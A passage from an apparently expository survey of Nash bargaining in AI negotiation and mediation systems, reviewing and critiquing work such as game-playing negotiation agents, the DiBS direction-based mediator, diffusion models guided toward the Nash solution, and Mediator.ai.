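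In the travel example, agent 2 might propose plan B and claim that it gives agent 1 a fraction of 0.9. The claimed total of 1.9 would beat an honest proposal of plan A. But B is really worth only 0.74 to agent 1, which would reject it and take 0.9 instead, leaving agent 2 with nothing. So exaggerating doesn't help agent 2, although the arbitrator needs a way to give agent 1 a payoff of exactly 0.9.

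### Negotiators that multiply payoffs

Shedlezki and Agmon's agents know the map and each other's destinations, but in most negotiations each side has to guess what the other wants. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Lanctot and colleagues trained agents for this harder problem and tested them with people.

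Their main test was a game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a total of five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. The players take turns proposing a division, for up to ten turns in all, and both get 0 if they don't agree. The disagreement point is therefore zero for both players, so the Nash objective is the product of their payoffs, with no unknown disagreement payoffs to subtract. Players can't propose lotteries, so the number of possible deals is finite.

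Before each move, an agent searches a tree of possible continuations. A generative model trained on earlier games produces guesses about the other player's values from the offers so far, and the agent plays out the negotiation under many of these guesses. At first the learned model did about as well as random guesses, but with more data it matched a model that used the exact probabilities. An agent with neither search nor a model of the other player's values needed many more games to do well against weak opponents, and it never caught up against the strongest.

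Li and colleagues used the Nash solution in two places, one of which was training. Training builds up a collection of strategies round by round. In each round, a selection rule decides which mixture of existing strategies a new one should learn to play against, and some of their rules maximise the Nash product. If the players can use a shared lottery over combinations of strategies, the logarithm of this product is concave, so a program can approach the maximum in small steps without getting stuck at a lower local maximum.

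The test of these selection rules used Colored Trails, a game in which players trade chips to move across a coloured board. Two proposers each make an offer to a third player, who can accept at most one. Nash-based rules took five of the top six places when ranked by how close their outcomes were to the Pareto optimal set. This is evidence that Nash-based rules help agents find efficient deals, but it doesn't show how the agents divide the gains.

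The other use was inside the tree search, where an agent can score each imagined deal by the product of both players' payoffs instead of its own payoff. Suppose the pool is one book, two hats and three balls. The agent values each book, hat and ball at 1, 3 and 1, and the other player values them at 2, 1 and 2. If the agent takes only the hats, it gets 6 and the other player gets 8, for a product of 48. If it also takes two balls, it gets 8 and the other player gets 4, for a product of 32. Scoring by the product therefore ranks the first deal higher, although the second gives the agent a larger payoff.

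Li and colleagues picked five agents to play against people, who earned extra money for each point. None of the five used the Nash-based selection rules, but Coop and Fair used the Nash product in their search. Li and colleagues chose Coop because it had the highest total payoff among more than 100 trained agents, and Fair because it had the least inequality. Comp1 and Comp2 were the most competitive. The fifth agent had learned by playing against itself, without search. In total, 129 people played 547 games against the agents, and other people played 483 games against each other.

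| Opponent | Person's average | Agent's average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught agent | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.1 |
| Comp1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.1 |
| Comp2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 33.1 |
| Coop | 6.71 | 6.17 | 41.4 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.2 |
| Another person | 6.93 | – | 48.0 |

(The last product assumes that both people average 6.93. For Comp2, the text of the paper gives 28.1 in one place, but 33.1 matches the averages.)

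Fair was the only agent whose games produced a combined payoff comparable to that of two people playing each other. People failed to reach agreement in one of their 483 games with each other, compared with 21 of their 547 games against agents.

The comparison between Fair and Comp2 comes closest to testing the Nash product, because the two agents had the same selection rule in training but scored imagined deals differently. Fair did better for both sides. However, Li and colleagues had picked the two agents for their opposite styles of play, and they suggest that Fair's success may be partly due to training against a wide range of strategies.

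The people who played against Fair got 1.4 points more than it did, because they mostly pursued their own payoffs while Fair considered both players' payoffs. Someone choosing an agent to negotiate for them would have done better with the self-taught one, which averaged 6.50 points against people, compared with 5.98 for Fair. That advantage may disappear if everyone makes the same choice. In games between agents, the product of the payoffs was 23.5 for the self-taught agent and 42.6 for Fair. Owners therefore have a reason to want the other side's agent to use the Nash product, but not necessarily their own agent. A mediator that acts for both sides applies the product to both, so neither side has to adopt it before the other does.

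## A mediator that sees directions of preference but no utilities

The negotiators in Li and colleagues' game played for points, so each side could put a number on every deal. People deciding how to invest a shared fund usually can't, but they can often tell which of two proposals they prefer. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) design a mediator that uses only the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current proposal. The paper uses costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so a party's gain is its disagreement cost minus its cost under the agreement.

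### Stretching a utility and bending it

Because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are affine invariant, they stay the same when someone rescales or shifts a party's utilities. They can change if the utilities keep the outcomes in the same order but the relative sizes of the gaps between them change. Gupta and colleagues call this a nonaffine transformation and give several ways it can happen. A party may exaggerate. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons may get the order right and the spacing wrong. Engineers also often replace a robot's real goal, which it either reaches or doesn't, with a hand-designed reward for progress.

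In their example, a proposal is a number x between 0 and 1. Party 1 wants 0 and has a cost of x², while party 2 wants 1 and has a cost of (x−1)². Each has a cost of 1 if they reach no agreement. The problem is symmetric, so both solutions select 0.5.

Squaring party 1's cost makes it x⁴. Party 1 still ranks every proposal as before, and its cost if there is no agreement is still 1. But the Nash solution now maximises (1 − x⁴)(2x − x²), which peaks at x ≈ 0.596. Each party's largest possible gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets 1 − x⁴ equal to 2x − x². This simplifies to x² = 1 − x, which gives x ≈ 0.618.

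| Party 1's cost | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x⁴ | 0.596 | 0.618 |
| x | 0.423 | 0.382 |

Squaring party 1's cost hurts it by making a compromise look almost as good as its favourite. At 0.5, the cost falls from 0.25 to 0.06. The last row shows that party 1 can gain from the opposite kind of transformation, which makes a compromise look worse.

This sensitivity is a fault only when the numbers come from something other than choices between gambles, as a reward model's usually do. When they do come from such choices, bending them changes which gambles the party prefers. In the first two rows, a coin toss between 0 and 1 has an average cost of 0.5 to party 1. If its cost is x², party 1 prefers the toss to a certain 0.8, which costs 0.64. If its cost is x⁴, it prefers the certain 0.8, which costs 0.41. The second row therefore describes a more cautious party,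 and both solutions give less to cautious parties. De Clippel (2009), who restates Nash's axioms for outcomes that include lotteries, emphasises that the Nash solution depends only on how the parties rank gambles, whatever numbers represent that ranking.

### What directions cannot reveal

Gupta and colleagues describe the mediator's information using two oracles, each of which answers one kind of question. A comparison oracle answers "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when the mediator asks whether a party prefers a new proposal to the current one. A direction oracle gives the direction in which the party's cost falls fastest, as an arrow of length 1, or gives no arrow if the party is already at its favourite proposal.

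A mediator can estimate a party's preferred direction from comparisons. It suggests many small random changes and asks whether the party prefers each one. It then averages the changes, reversing those the party rejected. The average points roughly in the preferred direction, and more questions make it more accurate.

Gupta and colleagues prove that no method can always find the Nash solution from direction oracles alone, even if all the costs are convex and smooth. The same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Their proof uses the fact that bending a cost changes how steeply it falls at each point but not the direction in which it falls fastest, so the direction oracles give the same answers whether party 1's cost is x² or x⁴. A method that relies on those answers therefore ends at the same proposal in both problems. But the Nash solution is 0.5 in one and 0.596 in the other, so the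 method must be wrong in at least one. Randomising doesn't help, because the method would have the same chance of each result in both problems.

Asking party 1 to compare proposals with having no agreement would not help either, since those answers are also the same in both problems. But a single question about a gamble would distinguish the two problems, because party 1 prefers the coin toss to 0.8 in only one of them. The proposition therefore applies to mediators that never ask about risk, not to every mediator that lacks numerical utilities.

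Kıbrıs (2012) explains an older result that creates a broader difficulty. With two parties, any rule that always gives both of them a gain over disagreement must change its choice under some bending of their utilities. To see why, suppose we bend party 1's cost in the example to x⁴ and party 2's to (1 − x²)². Both parties rank the proposals as before, but each proposal x now has the pair of costs that x² used to have. The set of possible pairs is unchanged, so a rule that uses only costs must select the same pair. If it used to select proposal 0.5, it now selects 0.707. Only proposals 0 and 1 keep their costs, and at each of those one party gains nothing. With three parties, the Shapley–Shubik rule avoids this difficulty.

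A rule for two parties that is never affected by bending therefore has to use something besides their utilities. Gupta and colleagues use the positions of the proposals.

### Weighting each direction by distance

The simplest method is to add up the parties' arrows and move the proposal slightly in the resulting direction. In the example, party 1's arrow always points towards 0 and party 2's towards 1, so the arrows cancel everywhere between 0 and 1, and a proposal that starts at 0.9 stays there.

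The Direction-based Bargaining Solution, or DiBS, gives more weight to a party that is further from its favourite proposal. It works as follows:

1. Find each party's favourite proposal, by asking the party or by using comparisons.
2. At the current proposal, get each party's arrow.
3. Multiply the arrow by the distance from the current proposal to that party's favourite.
4. Add up the results, move a small step in that direction, and repeat from step 2.

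In symbols, the next proposal is

x + α × [ ‖x − x₁*‖ o₁(x) + … + ‖x − x_N*‖ o_N(x) ],

where oᵢ(x) is party i's arrow, xᵢ* is its favourite, ‖x − xᵢ*‖ is the distance between the current proposal and that favourite, and α sets the size of the step.

At 0.9, party 1 is 0.9 from its favourite and party 2 is 0.1 from its own, so the sum is 0.8 toward party 1's favourite. With α at 0.25, the proposal moves to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, and approaches 0.5. The proposal takes the same path if party 1's cost is x⁴.

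When the proposals lie on a line, or when each party's preferred direction points straight at its favourite, DiBS ends at the average of the favourites. This average minimises the sum of squared distances to the favourites, so in these cases DiBS gives the same result as minimising a utilitarian sum in which each party's loss is the squared distance from its favourite, whatever its real loss is.

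The simple method does better with an odd number of parties on a line, because it then moves to the median of their favourite points. If three parties want 0, 0.4 and 0.6, it ends at 0.4, while DiBS ends at 0.33. The median is also harder to manipulate. If the third party claims to want 1, the simple method stays at 0.4, but DiBS moves to 0.47, closer to what that party really wants. Under DiBS, a party can therefore gain by misstating its favourite point, though not by exaggerating its costs.

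### What the theorems cover

DiBS stops only where the parties' weighted directions of preference sum to zero. Gupta and colleagues prove that every such point is Pareto stationary: some weighted average of the parties' cost gradients is zero, so no direction of movement lowers every party's cost to first order. If the costs are strictly convex, the point is also Pareto optimal. The rule treats the parties symmetrically, and applying an increasing nonlinear transformation to a party's cost changes neither its directions of preference nor its favourite outcome.

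They also state that DiBS converges from any starting proposal. The theorem assumes that the set of proposals is convex, that no efficient proposal lies on its edge, and that each cost is smooth and curves upwards at least as sharply as some parabola. The steps must also shrink, but slowly enough that the proposal doesn't get stuck early.

However, the proof of convergence has a gap. It relies on a matrix that describes how a party's weighted arrow changes from place to place. This matrix must be positive in every direction, but the proof checks only the party's preferred direction and the directions at right angles to it. Suppose a party's cost is x² + 100y², where x and y are the coordinates of a proposal. At (1, 0.01), the matrix is positive in the directions checked but negative in between, for example along (10, 1). DiBS may still always converge under these assumptions, but the proof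 doesn't establish it.

A follow-up, *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), drops the assumption of convexity and proves the weaker result that the proposals keep returning ever closer to some Pareto stationary point, though they may not converge to it.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that DiBS satisfies Nash's independence axiom if it has only one stopping point. But they assume that efficient proposals lie inside the set, so the theorem covers only cases in which every favourite remains available. If we shorten the interval in the example to run from 0.4 to 1, party 1's favourite becomes 0.4 and DiBS moves from 0.5 to 0.7, although 0.5 is still available. The favourites affect DiBS here much as the ideal point affects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

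### Formations and portfolios

In the first of two experiments, Gupta and colleagues had ten agents agree on where each should stand in a 10-by-10 square. Each agent wanted to be near the centre, about 0.55 from agents in its own group (odd- or even-numbered) and about 2.75 from agents in the other group. The agents started on a circle of radius 3, and DiBS and the Nash method each ran for 5,000 steps. The agents' cost functions are not convex, so the convergence theorem does not apply, but all the methods reached a result.

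With the original costs, all three rules produced reasonable formations. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky kept the groups slightly tighter, and DiBS kept the agents slightly closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues then squared the size of the odd-numbered agents' costs while keeping their signs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formations shifted in favour of those agents, but the DiBS formation stayed balanced. Gupta and colleagues present the formations as pictures and don't measure how much each agent gained or lost.

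Squaring the odd agents' costs squared their gains, because the disagreement cost was 0 and all the agents' costs were negative. In the Nash product, this has the same effect as giving each odd agent an exponent of 2, or twice the bargaining power of an even one, which explains the Nash result.

The other comparison is less informative because the program did not compute the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It added up the agents' raw gains and subtracted a penalty for inequality, without dividing by the most each agent could gain. This makes little difference while all the agents have the same kind of cost. But just multiplying the odd agents' costs by ten would shift a sum of raw gains, while leaving the real Kalai–Smorodinsky solution unchanged.

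The second experiment tested how well DiBS works when it has to estimate directions from comparisons. A mediator divided a fund between 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks on behalf of ten investors. Each investor weighed risk against expected return and estimated both from a different period of real share prices, ranging from the last five days of the data to all eight years. Gupta and colleagues generated 100 scenarios for each number of stocks. They compared the portfolio DiBS reached using exact directions with the one it reached when each investor answered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 questions at every step.

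They measured the error as the distance between the mediator's portfolio and the exact one, divided by the distance between the starting portfolio and the exact one. An error of 0 means that the mediator reached the exact portfolio, and an error of 1 means that it ended as far away as it began. The error fell when the mediator asked more questions, and more questions were needed when there were more stocks. The median error stayed below 1 even when the mediator asked far fewer questions per step than there were stocks.

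This is encouraging, but the standard is low, and the number of questions is a practical problem. The program could run for 1,000 steps, so ten questions per step could mean 10,000 questions for each investor. A person wouldn't answer that many, though a model of the person's preferences could. The answers would then depend on the model, which may be wrong about which portfolio the investor prefers. DiBS corrects for errors in the strength of a preference, but an error in the order of preferences would give it the wrong directions.

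### Ten tasks for a robot arm

Murthy and colleagues adapted DiBS to train one network on several tasks, as Nash-MTL does. They trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as reaching a point and opening a window, and then repeated the training after applying a nonlinear transformation to the reward for one task. For reaching, they raised the reward to the fourth power and kept its sign. The table gives the fraction of tasks the arm completed, averaged over ten runs. FAMO is a method for improving whichever task is doing worst.

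| Method | No reward bent | Reaching bent | Window bent | Peg insertion bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiBS, one step | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| FAMO | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Plain sum | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.97 | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Nash-MTL did best with the original rewards, but after each change its training became so unstable that the simulator repeatedly produced errors. DiBS did best in all three cases with changed rewards. Its score still varied because a robot's rewards add up over time, and transforming each one nonlinearly can change which behaviour earns the highest total.

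These results support using arrows of equal length more than they support weighting by distance. For each update, DiBS considers only changes within a small radius of the current network, so the best change for every task is the same distance away. The weights are therefore equal on the first step, and the one-step version simply adds the arrows, the method Gupta and colleagues rejected.

Bending a task's loss (the quantity that training reduces) changes only the length of its gradient at any given point, and that length does not affect an exact Nash step. Murthy and colleagues attribute Nash-MTL's poor performance to the Nash solution's sensitivity to bending, but it more likely comes from computing the step when some gradients are enormously longer than others, and from the way bent rewards change what the robot learns. Nash-MTL avoids the impossibility result because it applies the Nash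 solution to one small update at a time, not to the whole problem.

### When the description of a proposal changes the result

To be immune to bending, DiBS has to compare distances between proposals, so its suggestion depends on how the mediator describes them. Suppose two neighbours are planning a square flower bed. One wants no bed, and the other wants one with sides of 10 metres. If the mediator describes proposals by side length, DiBS suggests 5 metres, or 25 square metres. If it describes them by area, DiBS suggests 50 square metres, with sides of about 7.1 metres. The neighbours' preferences are the same in both cases. Given the neighbours' utilities, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would not depend on the description.

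The units also matter when a proposal has several parts. If a job offer consists of a salary and days of leave, writing the salary in pounds instead of thousands of pounds makes salary differences a thousand times larger. It also changes the directions of fastest improvement, because these depend on how much salary or leave counts as a step of length 1.

In the experiments, the agents' positions were all in the same units, and every share of the fund was a fraction of the same money. A custody agreement has no such natural scale, so someone would have to decide what difference in weekends counts as equal to the difference between two schools. That decision affects who gets what, much as the choice of utility scale does under the utilitarian sum, although the parties may find it easier to see and discuss than a utility scale.

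Like the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, DiBS does not account for how much more one party has at stake. It proposes the same flower bed whether the neighbour who wants no flowers is mildly bored by them or severely allergic.

### Proposals that a party would refuse

Gupta and colleagues include disagreement costs in their definition of a bargaining problem and assume that some proposal is better than disagreement for every party. But the DiBS update doesn't use these costs, and none of the theorems guarantees that every party would accept the final proposal.

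DiBS may propose a compromise that leaves one party worse off than its outside option. In the original example, with costs of x² and (x−1)², suppose party 1 finds an outside option that costs it only 0.16. It will now accept only proposals below 0.4. Party 2 still has a disagreement cost of 1, so any proposal between 0 and 0.4 would make both better off. The Nash solution moves to about 0.22 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.24. DiBS still proposes 0.5, at a cost of 0.25 to party 1, so party 1 is better off walking away.

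Gupta and colleagues discuss earlier direction-based methods that move only when both parties gain. If such a method starts from the status quo, neither party can end up worse off, but it may stop at a point that heavily favours one side. DiBS avoids lopsided results by giving up that protection. Suppose the status quo is 0.2 and stays in place unless both parties agree to change it. Any move would hurt one of them, so they would not agree to one, but DiBS would still move to 0.5. An arbitrator with authority over both parties might want that result, but a mediator that needs party 1's consent could not get it.

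A designer could repair this without asking for utilities. The mediator would ask each party whether it prefers a proposal to no agreement, exclude the proposals that either would refuse, and apply DiBS to the rest. In the example with the outside option, the remaining proposals run from 0 to 0.4, and DiBS selects 0.2. Bending still has no effect, because the added questions are also yes-or-no. But the theorems no longer apply directly, because the parties' best remaining proposals lie on the edge of the set.

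The repair also makes threats worthwhile again. If party 2 can spoil party 1's outside option, so that party 1 would accept anything up to 0.8, the proposal moves from 0.2 to 0.4. Without the repair, the same threat would leave the DiBS proposal at 0.5 but would make party 1 accept a proposal it would otherwise refuse.

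## A generative model steered towards the Nash solution

DiBS has to question the parties afresh in every dispute. A mediator could instead learn from records of past negotiations and propose an outcome immediately. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, argue that a model trained to imitate past agreements also learns people's mistakes. Negotiators anchor on the first offer they hear, fear losses more than they value gains, and accept early deals when better ones are available. Singh and colleagues therefore train a model on past agreements but steer its proposals towards the Nash solution as it generates them.

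### How well people bargain

They use two collections of human negotiations. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) recorded 5,808 conversations between people playing the game with books, hats and balls that Li and colleagues used to test their agents. In *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) had pairs of people play campsite neighbours who divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each camper is randomly assigned an order of priority for the three goods, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points accordingly, so the whole supply is worth 36. Walking away is worth 5 points to each camper, and only 36 of the 1,030 conversations ended that way.

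The evidence that people bargain badly is mixed. Lewis and colleagues found that 76.9 per cent of the agreements between people were Pareto optimal. For a network trained purely to imitate those people, the figure was 49.6 per cent when it negotiated with a copy of itself, because it compromised too readily. Some of the network's inefficiency therefore came from the imitation rather than from the people it imitated.

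In the sample conversation that Chawla and colleagues print, one camper ranks water first, then food, then firewood, and the other ranks food first, then firewood, then water. The first takes all the water and one package of food, for 19 points, and the other takes the rest, for 22. The product of their scores is 418, the highest possible for any division of the nine packages. These two found the Nash solution without any help, though we can't judge from one conversation how well people usually do.

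### From noise to a proposal

Singh and colleagues' model generates a utility between 0 and 1 for each of the two parties, but not a division of goods such as firewood. For each party, it takes a disagreement utility, a budget and a priority weight as input. A graph attention network encodes these inputs as 64 numbers and learns how much each party's inputs should affect the encoding of the other's.

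A diffusion model then turns this summary into a proposal. During training, the program takes the pair of utilities from a past agreement, adds random noise, and trains a network to predict the noise. To generate a proposal, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over 10 or 15 steps, estimating the finished pair at each step. Without steering, it produces pairs that resemble past agreements.

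The Nash objective enters as a penalty that the program calculates for each guess in roughly the last quarter to two fifths of the process. The penalty has three parts:

- It falls as the logarithm of the Nash product rises.
- It rises if either party is close to or below its disagreement utility.
- It rises if the guess leaves the assumed feasible set, a quarter circle in which u₁² + u₂² is at most 1.

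At each step, the program moves the guess a short way in the direction that reduces the penalty fastest. If the new guess lies outside the quarter circle, the program pulls it back to the edge. Singh and colleagues also add the penalty to the training objective in the second half of training. The method takes the disagreement utilities as inputs throughout and doesn't estimate them, which Singh and colleagues list as a limitation.

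A negative gain has no logarithm, so Singh and colleagues replace each gain g with log(1 + eᵍ), which is always positive. This weakens the Nash part because it makes gains between 0 and 1 much more alike. If the parties have gained 0.4 and 0.1, the true Nash objective gives the second party four times as much weight as the first, but the substitute gives it only 1.08 times as much. If the disagreement utilities are 0.05 and 0.4, the Nash solution on the quarter circle is about (0.60, 0.80), but with the paper's settings for its synthetic data, the penalty along the arc is lowest at about (0.67, 0.74).

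They also prove that if the second part of the penalty is strong enough, a guided proposal will reach the region both parties would accept. But the program caps the length of every correction, so a stronger penalty changes only the correction's direction, and the proof doesn't cover capped corrections.

### Correcting a finished proposal

Singh and colleagues argue against the simpler method of correcting the model's finished proposal, because stretching a poor proposal out to the frontier preserves its imbalance. With disagreement utilities of zero, a proposal with utilities (0.1, 0.02) becomes (0.98, 0.20), with a product of 0.19, while the Nash solution at (0.71, 0.71) has a product of 0.5. Corrections during generation can change the balance between the parties as well as the size of their gains.

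This is a good objection to stretching, but there are better ways to correct a draft. The program could apply the same kind of guidance to the finished pair, as many times as necessary. On a quarter circle the Nash product has a single peak, so an ordinary optimisation program would find it from any acceptable starting point. Singh and colleagues reply that such programs need to know the frontier, which is unknown in real negotiations, but their own penalty already contains a frontier.

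### The scores and the quarter circle

Singh and colleagues tested the method on the two human collections and on 25,000 synthetic negotiations with disagreement utilities drawn at random between 0.05 and 0.4. Their main measure, Nash efficiency, is the average product of gains divided by the average product at the Nash solution. The baselines include a network that predicts the recorded utilities directly and two other kinds of generative model. One is a variational autoencoder, which generates examples from a compressed code. The other is an adversarial network, which is trained to produce examples that a second network misclassifies as real.

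| Nash efficiency | Synthetic | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 40.1% | 0.03% | 61.8% |
| Variational autoencoder | 33.9% | 0.03% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial network | 39.6% | 0.00% | 68.4% |
| Diffusion without guidance | 24.3% | 5.6% | 67.5% |
| Correction afterwards | 50.6% | 5.9% | 65.7% |
| Guidance at every step | 59.3% | 45.7% | 88.1% |
| Guidance in the last steps | 99.5% | 54.2% | 88.7% |

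On the synthetic data, the unguided model left at least one party below its disagreement utility in 6.1 per cent of cases, and the guided model never did. Guidance from the start did worse than late guidance, probably because early guesses are mostly noise.

The synthetic result is less impressive than it looks. The reported products fit the same quarter circle that the penalty uses. On that set, a program that always answered (0.71, 0.71), regardless of the parties, would score about 98.7 per cent and never leave anyone below a disagreement utility of 0.4.

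For the human data, dividing the guided model's average product by its efficiency gives 0.50 in both collections. That is the highest product on the quarter circle when both disagreement utilities are zero, so the target was (0.71, 0.71) in every negotiation, whatever the parties wanted. If Singh and colleagues scaled the campers' points to between 0 and 1 by dividing by 36, this target would give each camper about 25 points, but no split gives the two more than 42 in total. The sample conversation, which ended at the Nash solution, would have an efficiency of 64 per cent.

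In Deal or No Deal, the quarter circle can be too small to include every possible deal. Lewis and colleagues print a conversation in which a program gets 10 points out of 10 and a person gets 6, the highest product of the two scores available. Singh and colleagues' method would treat this deal as impossible and shrink the scores to about 8.6 and 5.1.

The near-zero scores for imitation on CaSiNo are also suspicious. Even the most wasteful way to hand out all the packages gives the campers 30 points between them, so a network that predicted the average human deal should score at least about 35 per cent on the same scale, not 0.03. How the data were prepared probably explains this better than the campers' psychology does.

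Every method in the table kept both parties at or above their disagreement utilities in all the human cases. This was guaranteed, because the disagreement utilities were set to zero and no utility could be negative. A camper who walks away actually gets 5 points, and many of the imitators' proposals must have given at least one party less than that.

Singh and colleagues also chose the guidance settings by their results on the test data, which tends to inflate scores. Across a grid of step sizes and starting times on the synthetic data, efficiency ranged only from 2.5 to 20 per cent, so the final 99.5 per cent depends heavily on the other settings. The experiments show that guidance can pull a diffusion model away from its training data and towards a chosen point, but not that this point was the Nash solution of the negotiations people actually had.

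### Steering a car price to the midpoint

An earlier system, from Shea and Yu's (2024) *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, negotiates the price of a used Honda in words. It plays the seller in a business-school exercise. The seller can get $12,500 from a dealer, and the buyer can't pay more than $13,500. These are their reservation prices, the worst each can accept, and neither knows the other's. The system aims for the egalitarian solution, which here is the midpoint, $13,000. When both sides value money in proportion to its amount, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are also $13,000, so the exercise can't distinguish between the three rules.

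The system starts from the market range for similar cars and narrows its estimate of the available gain as offers come in. Before each offer, the language model GPT-3.5 suggests five prices that a person might plausibly name. A tree search, similar to the one Li and colleagues used, looks ahead from each price, and a second network estimates how good the resulting positions are. Shea and Yu trained that network on 200 simulated games. The reward is the smaller of the two sides' gains, with a minus sign if the seller gets less than its egalitarian share. Shea and Yu assume each side gets $100 from disagreement and subtract this from its gain, so the reward is 400 at a price of $13,000, 200 at $13,200 and −200 at $12,800. GPT-3.5 then puts the chosen offer into words.

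In 100 simulated negotiations between the new system as seller and a GPT-4 buyer, the two sides' gains differed by an average of $120. The difference was $570 when GPT-4 was the seller and $360 when the new system ran without its search. GPT-4's average price was slightly closer to $13,000, but only because deals favouring the buyer and deals favouring the seller cancelled out.

Thirty people then bargained with both sellers. The average difference was $300 with the new system and $610 with GPT-4. GPT-4 sold at an average of $12,702, and some people found it too easy to beat. Aiming for the midpoint also earned the seller $330 more. People rated the two about equally as negotiators and on how human they seemed. But nobody had told GPT-4 to aim for equal gains, so the comparison is partly between two different goals.

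Shea and Yu removed every conversation in which a seller agreed to less than $12,500, so their results don't show how often the system would leave its owner below the fallback. They also tested it against buyers that insisted on keeping up to 80 per cent of the gain they thought was available, and the average difference stayed at $150 or less. But if negotiations run long, the system lowers its price to $12,600 and stays there. A buyer who knew this could wait and take $900 of the $1,000.

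### Utilities that the experimenter assigns

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what each outcome was worth, which let them calculate the right answer and check whether a program found it. But the answer depends on those values. Suppose the first camper's packages of water, food and firewood were worth 6, 3 and 1 points instead of 5, 4 and 3. The order of priority is the same, but the Nash solution would now give that camper only the water, and the package of food would go to the neighbour. A mediator in a real dispute would have to find out how much each outcome was worth to each side before it could aim for the Nash solution.

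People also care about things that earn no points. Chawla and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between campers' points and their satisfaction with the outcome, so points account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Some campers were content with a poor score because they found the other's reasons convincing. In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, people often took nothing rather than give in to a stubborn program, and the most demanding version of the program reached agreement only 57 per cent of the time. On the assigned scale, refusing is a mistake, because any points are better than none. Shea and Yu treated similar refusals as irrational or as misunderstandings and removed them from their results. Yet they based their $100 disagreement value on evidence that people turn down small gains. If people would rather have no deal than a humiliating one, the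 assigned disagreement point is wrong, and so is the Nash solution calculated from it.

Even the $13,000 midpoint of the car price splits the gains equally only if the scoring leaves out how much the buyer prefers the Honda. According to the buyer's instructions, the alternative is a Ford at $13,500, which the buyer likes much less. If owning the Honda is worth $1,000 more to the buyer than owning the Ford, then at $13,000 the buyer gains $1,500 and the seller gains $500. Equal gains would require a price of $13,500.

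## Mediator.ai and language-model mediators for human disputes

In those experiments, the researchers told people what each outcome was worth. People in a real dispute have to work that out for themselves, and few can put a number on a custody schedule or a share in a business. In April 2026, Ian Clarke, the founder of the peer-to-peer network Freenet, launched Mediator.ai, which uses a language model to estimate those values for them (EarlyTerms, *Mediator AI*, 2026).

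In *Show HN*, posted on Hacker News under the username sanity, Clarke explained that he learned of the Nash solution eight years earlier, when he and his fiancée hired a mediator to help with a prenuptial agreement. He wondered why nobody seemed to use it, and concluded that the obstacle was that it requires a utility function for each party, which even experts struggle to write for a complicated negotiation.

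### From an interview to a Nash product

A language model first interviews each party in private about what they want. A genetic algorithm then searches for an agreement. Such algorithms repeatedly combine and alter the better candidates in a pool and drop the worse ones. Clarke found that language models are poor at stating the utility of a draft agreement but good at judging which of two drafts someone would prefer, so the system estimates utilities from these comparisons. According to EarlyTerms, the system scores the drafts by their Nash product. The parties then see the best draft, and either can reject it.

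Comparing drafts only with each other doesn't show how each party values them relative to no agreement, a problem Zhong and colleagues also had. A mediator could fix this by including "no agreement" among the options it compares. If it used the same model of choice as Zhong and colleagues, a party's estimated gain from a draft would be 2 when the language model, acting on that party's behalf, chooses the draft over no agreement 88 per cent of the time, and 1 when it does so 73 per cent of the time.

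The sizes of these gains are harder to trust. Suppose a new draft of an employment contract gives the employee an extra $10 and changes nothing else. Because it is obviously better for her, a language model might pick it over the original 99 times in 100, which makes the estimated difference 4.6. Another draft offers much more interesting work at a slightly lower salary. The model picks it over the original only 88 times in 100 because the trade-off is hard to weigh, so the estimated difference is 2, although the change may matter far more to her than $10. Comparisons can therefore misjudge the gaps between drafts even when they rank the drafts correctly, and Gupta and colleagues showed that this kind of distortion can change the Nash solution.

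Clarke describes the goal as an agreement that all parties are likely to accept. The Nash product is proportional to the chance that they all accept a draft if each party's chance of accepting is proportional to its gain and the parties decide independently. If a gain of 10 would make acceptance certain, both parties have an 18 per cent chance of accepting a draft with gains of 9 and 2, and a 16 per cent chance of accepting one with gains of 4 and 4. But people often turn down small shares out of pride. If the second party would refuse any gain below 3, the first draft has no chance, though its Nash product is still higher.

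### The bakery

The main example on the company's website is a fictional bakery. Maya and Daniel agreed to own it equally, but after a year and a half Maya, who runs the business, wants 70 per cent. Daniel does the baking and has taken a second job that pays the rent on the flat they share. He wants to keep his half. Mediator.ai proposes 60 per cent for Maya and 40 per cent for Daniel, who can get back to half if he commits to the bakery again.

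Several readers thought this merely split the difference. Clarke replied that the interesting part was the rest of the package. It includes a salary for managing the business and a mutual waiver of claims from the first 18 months, which settles what Daniel paid in rent. It also includes a buy-out clause that lets one partner name a price, at which the other must choose to buy or sell.

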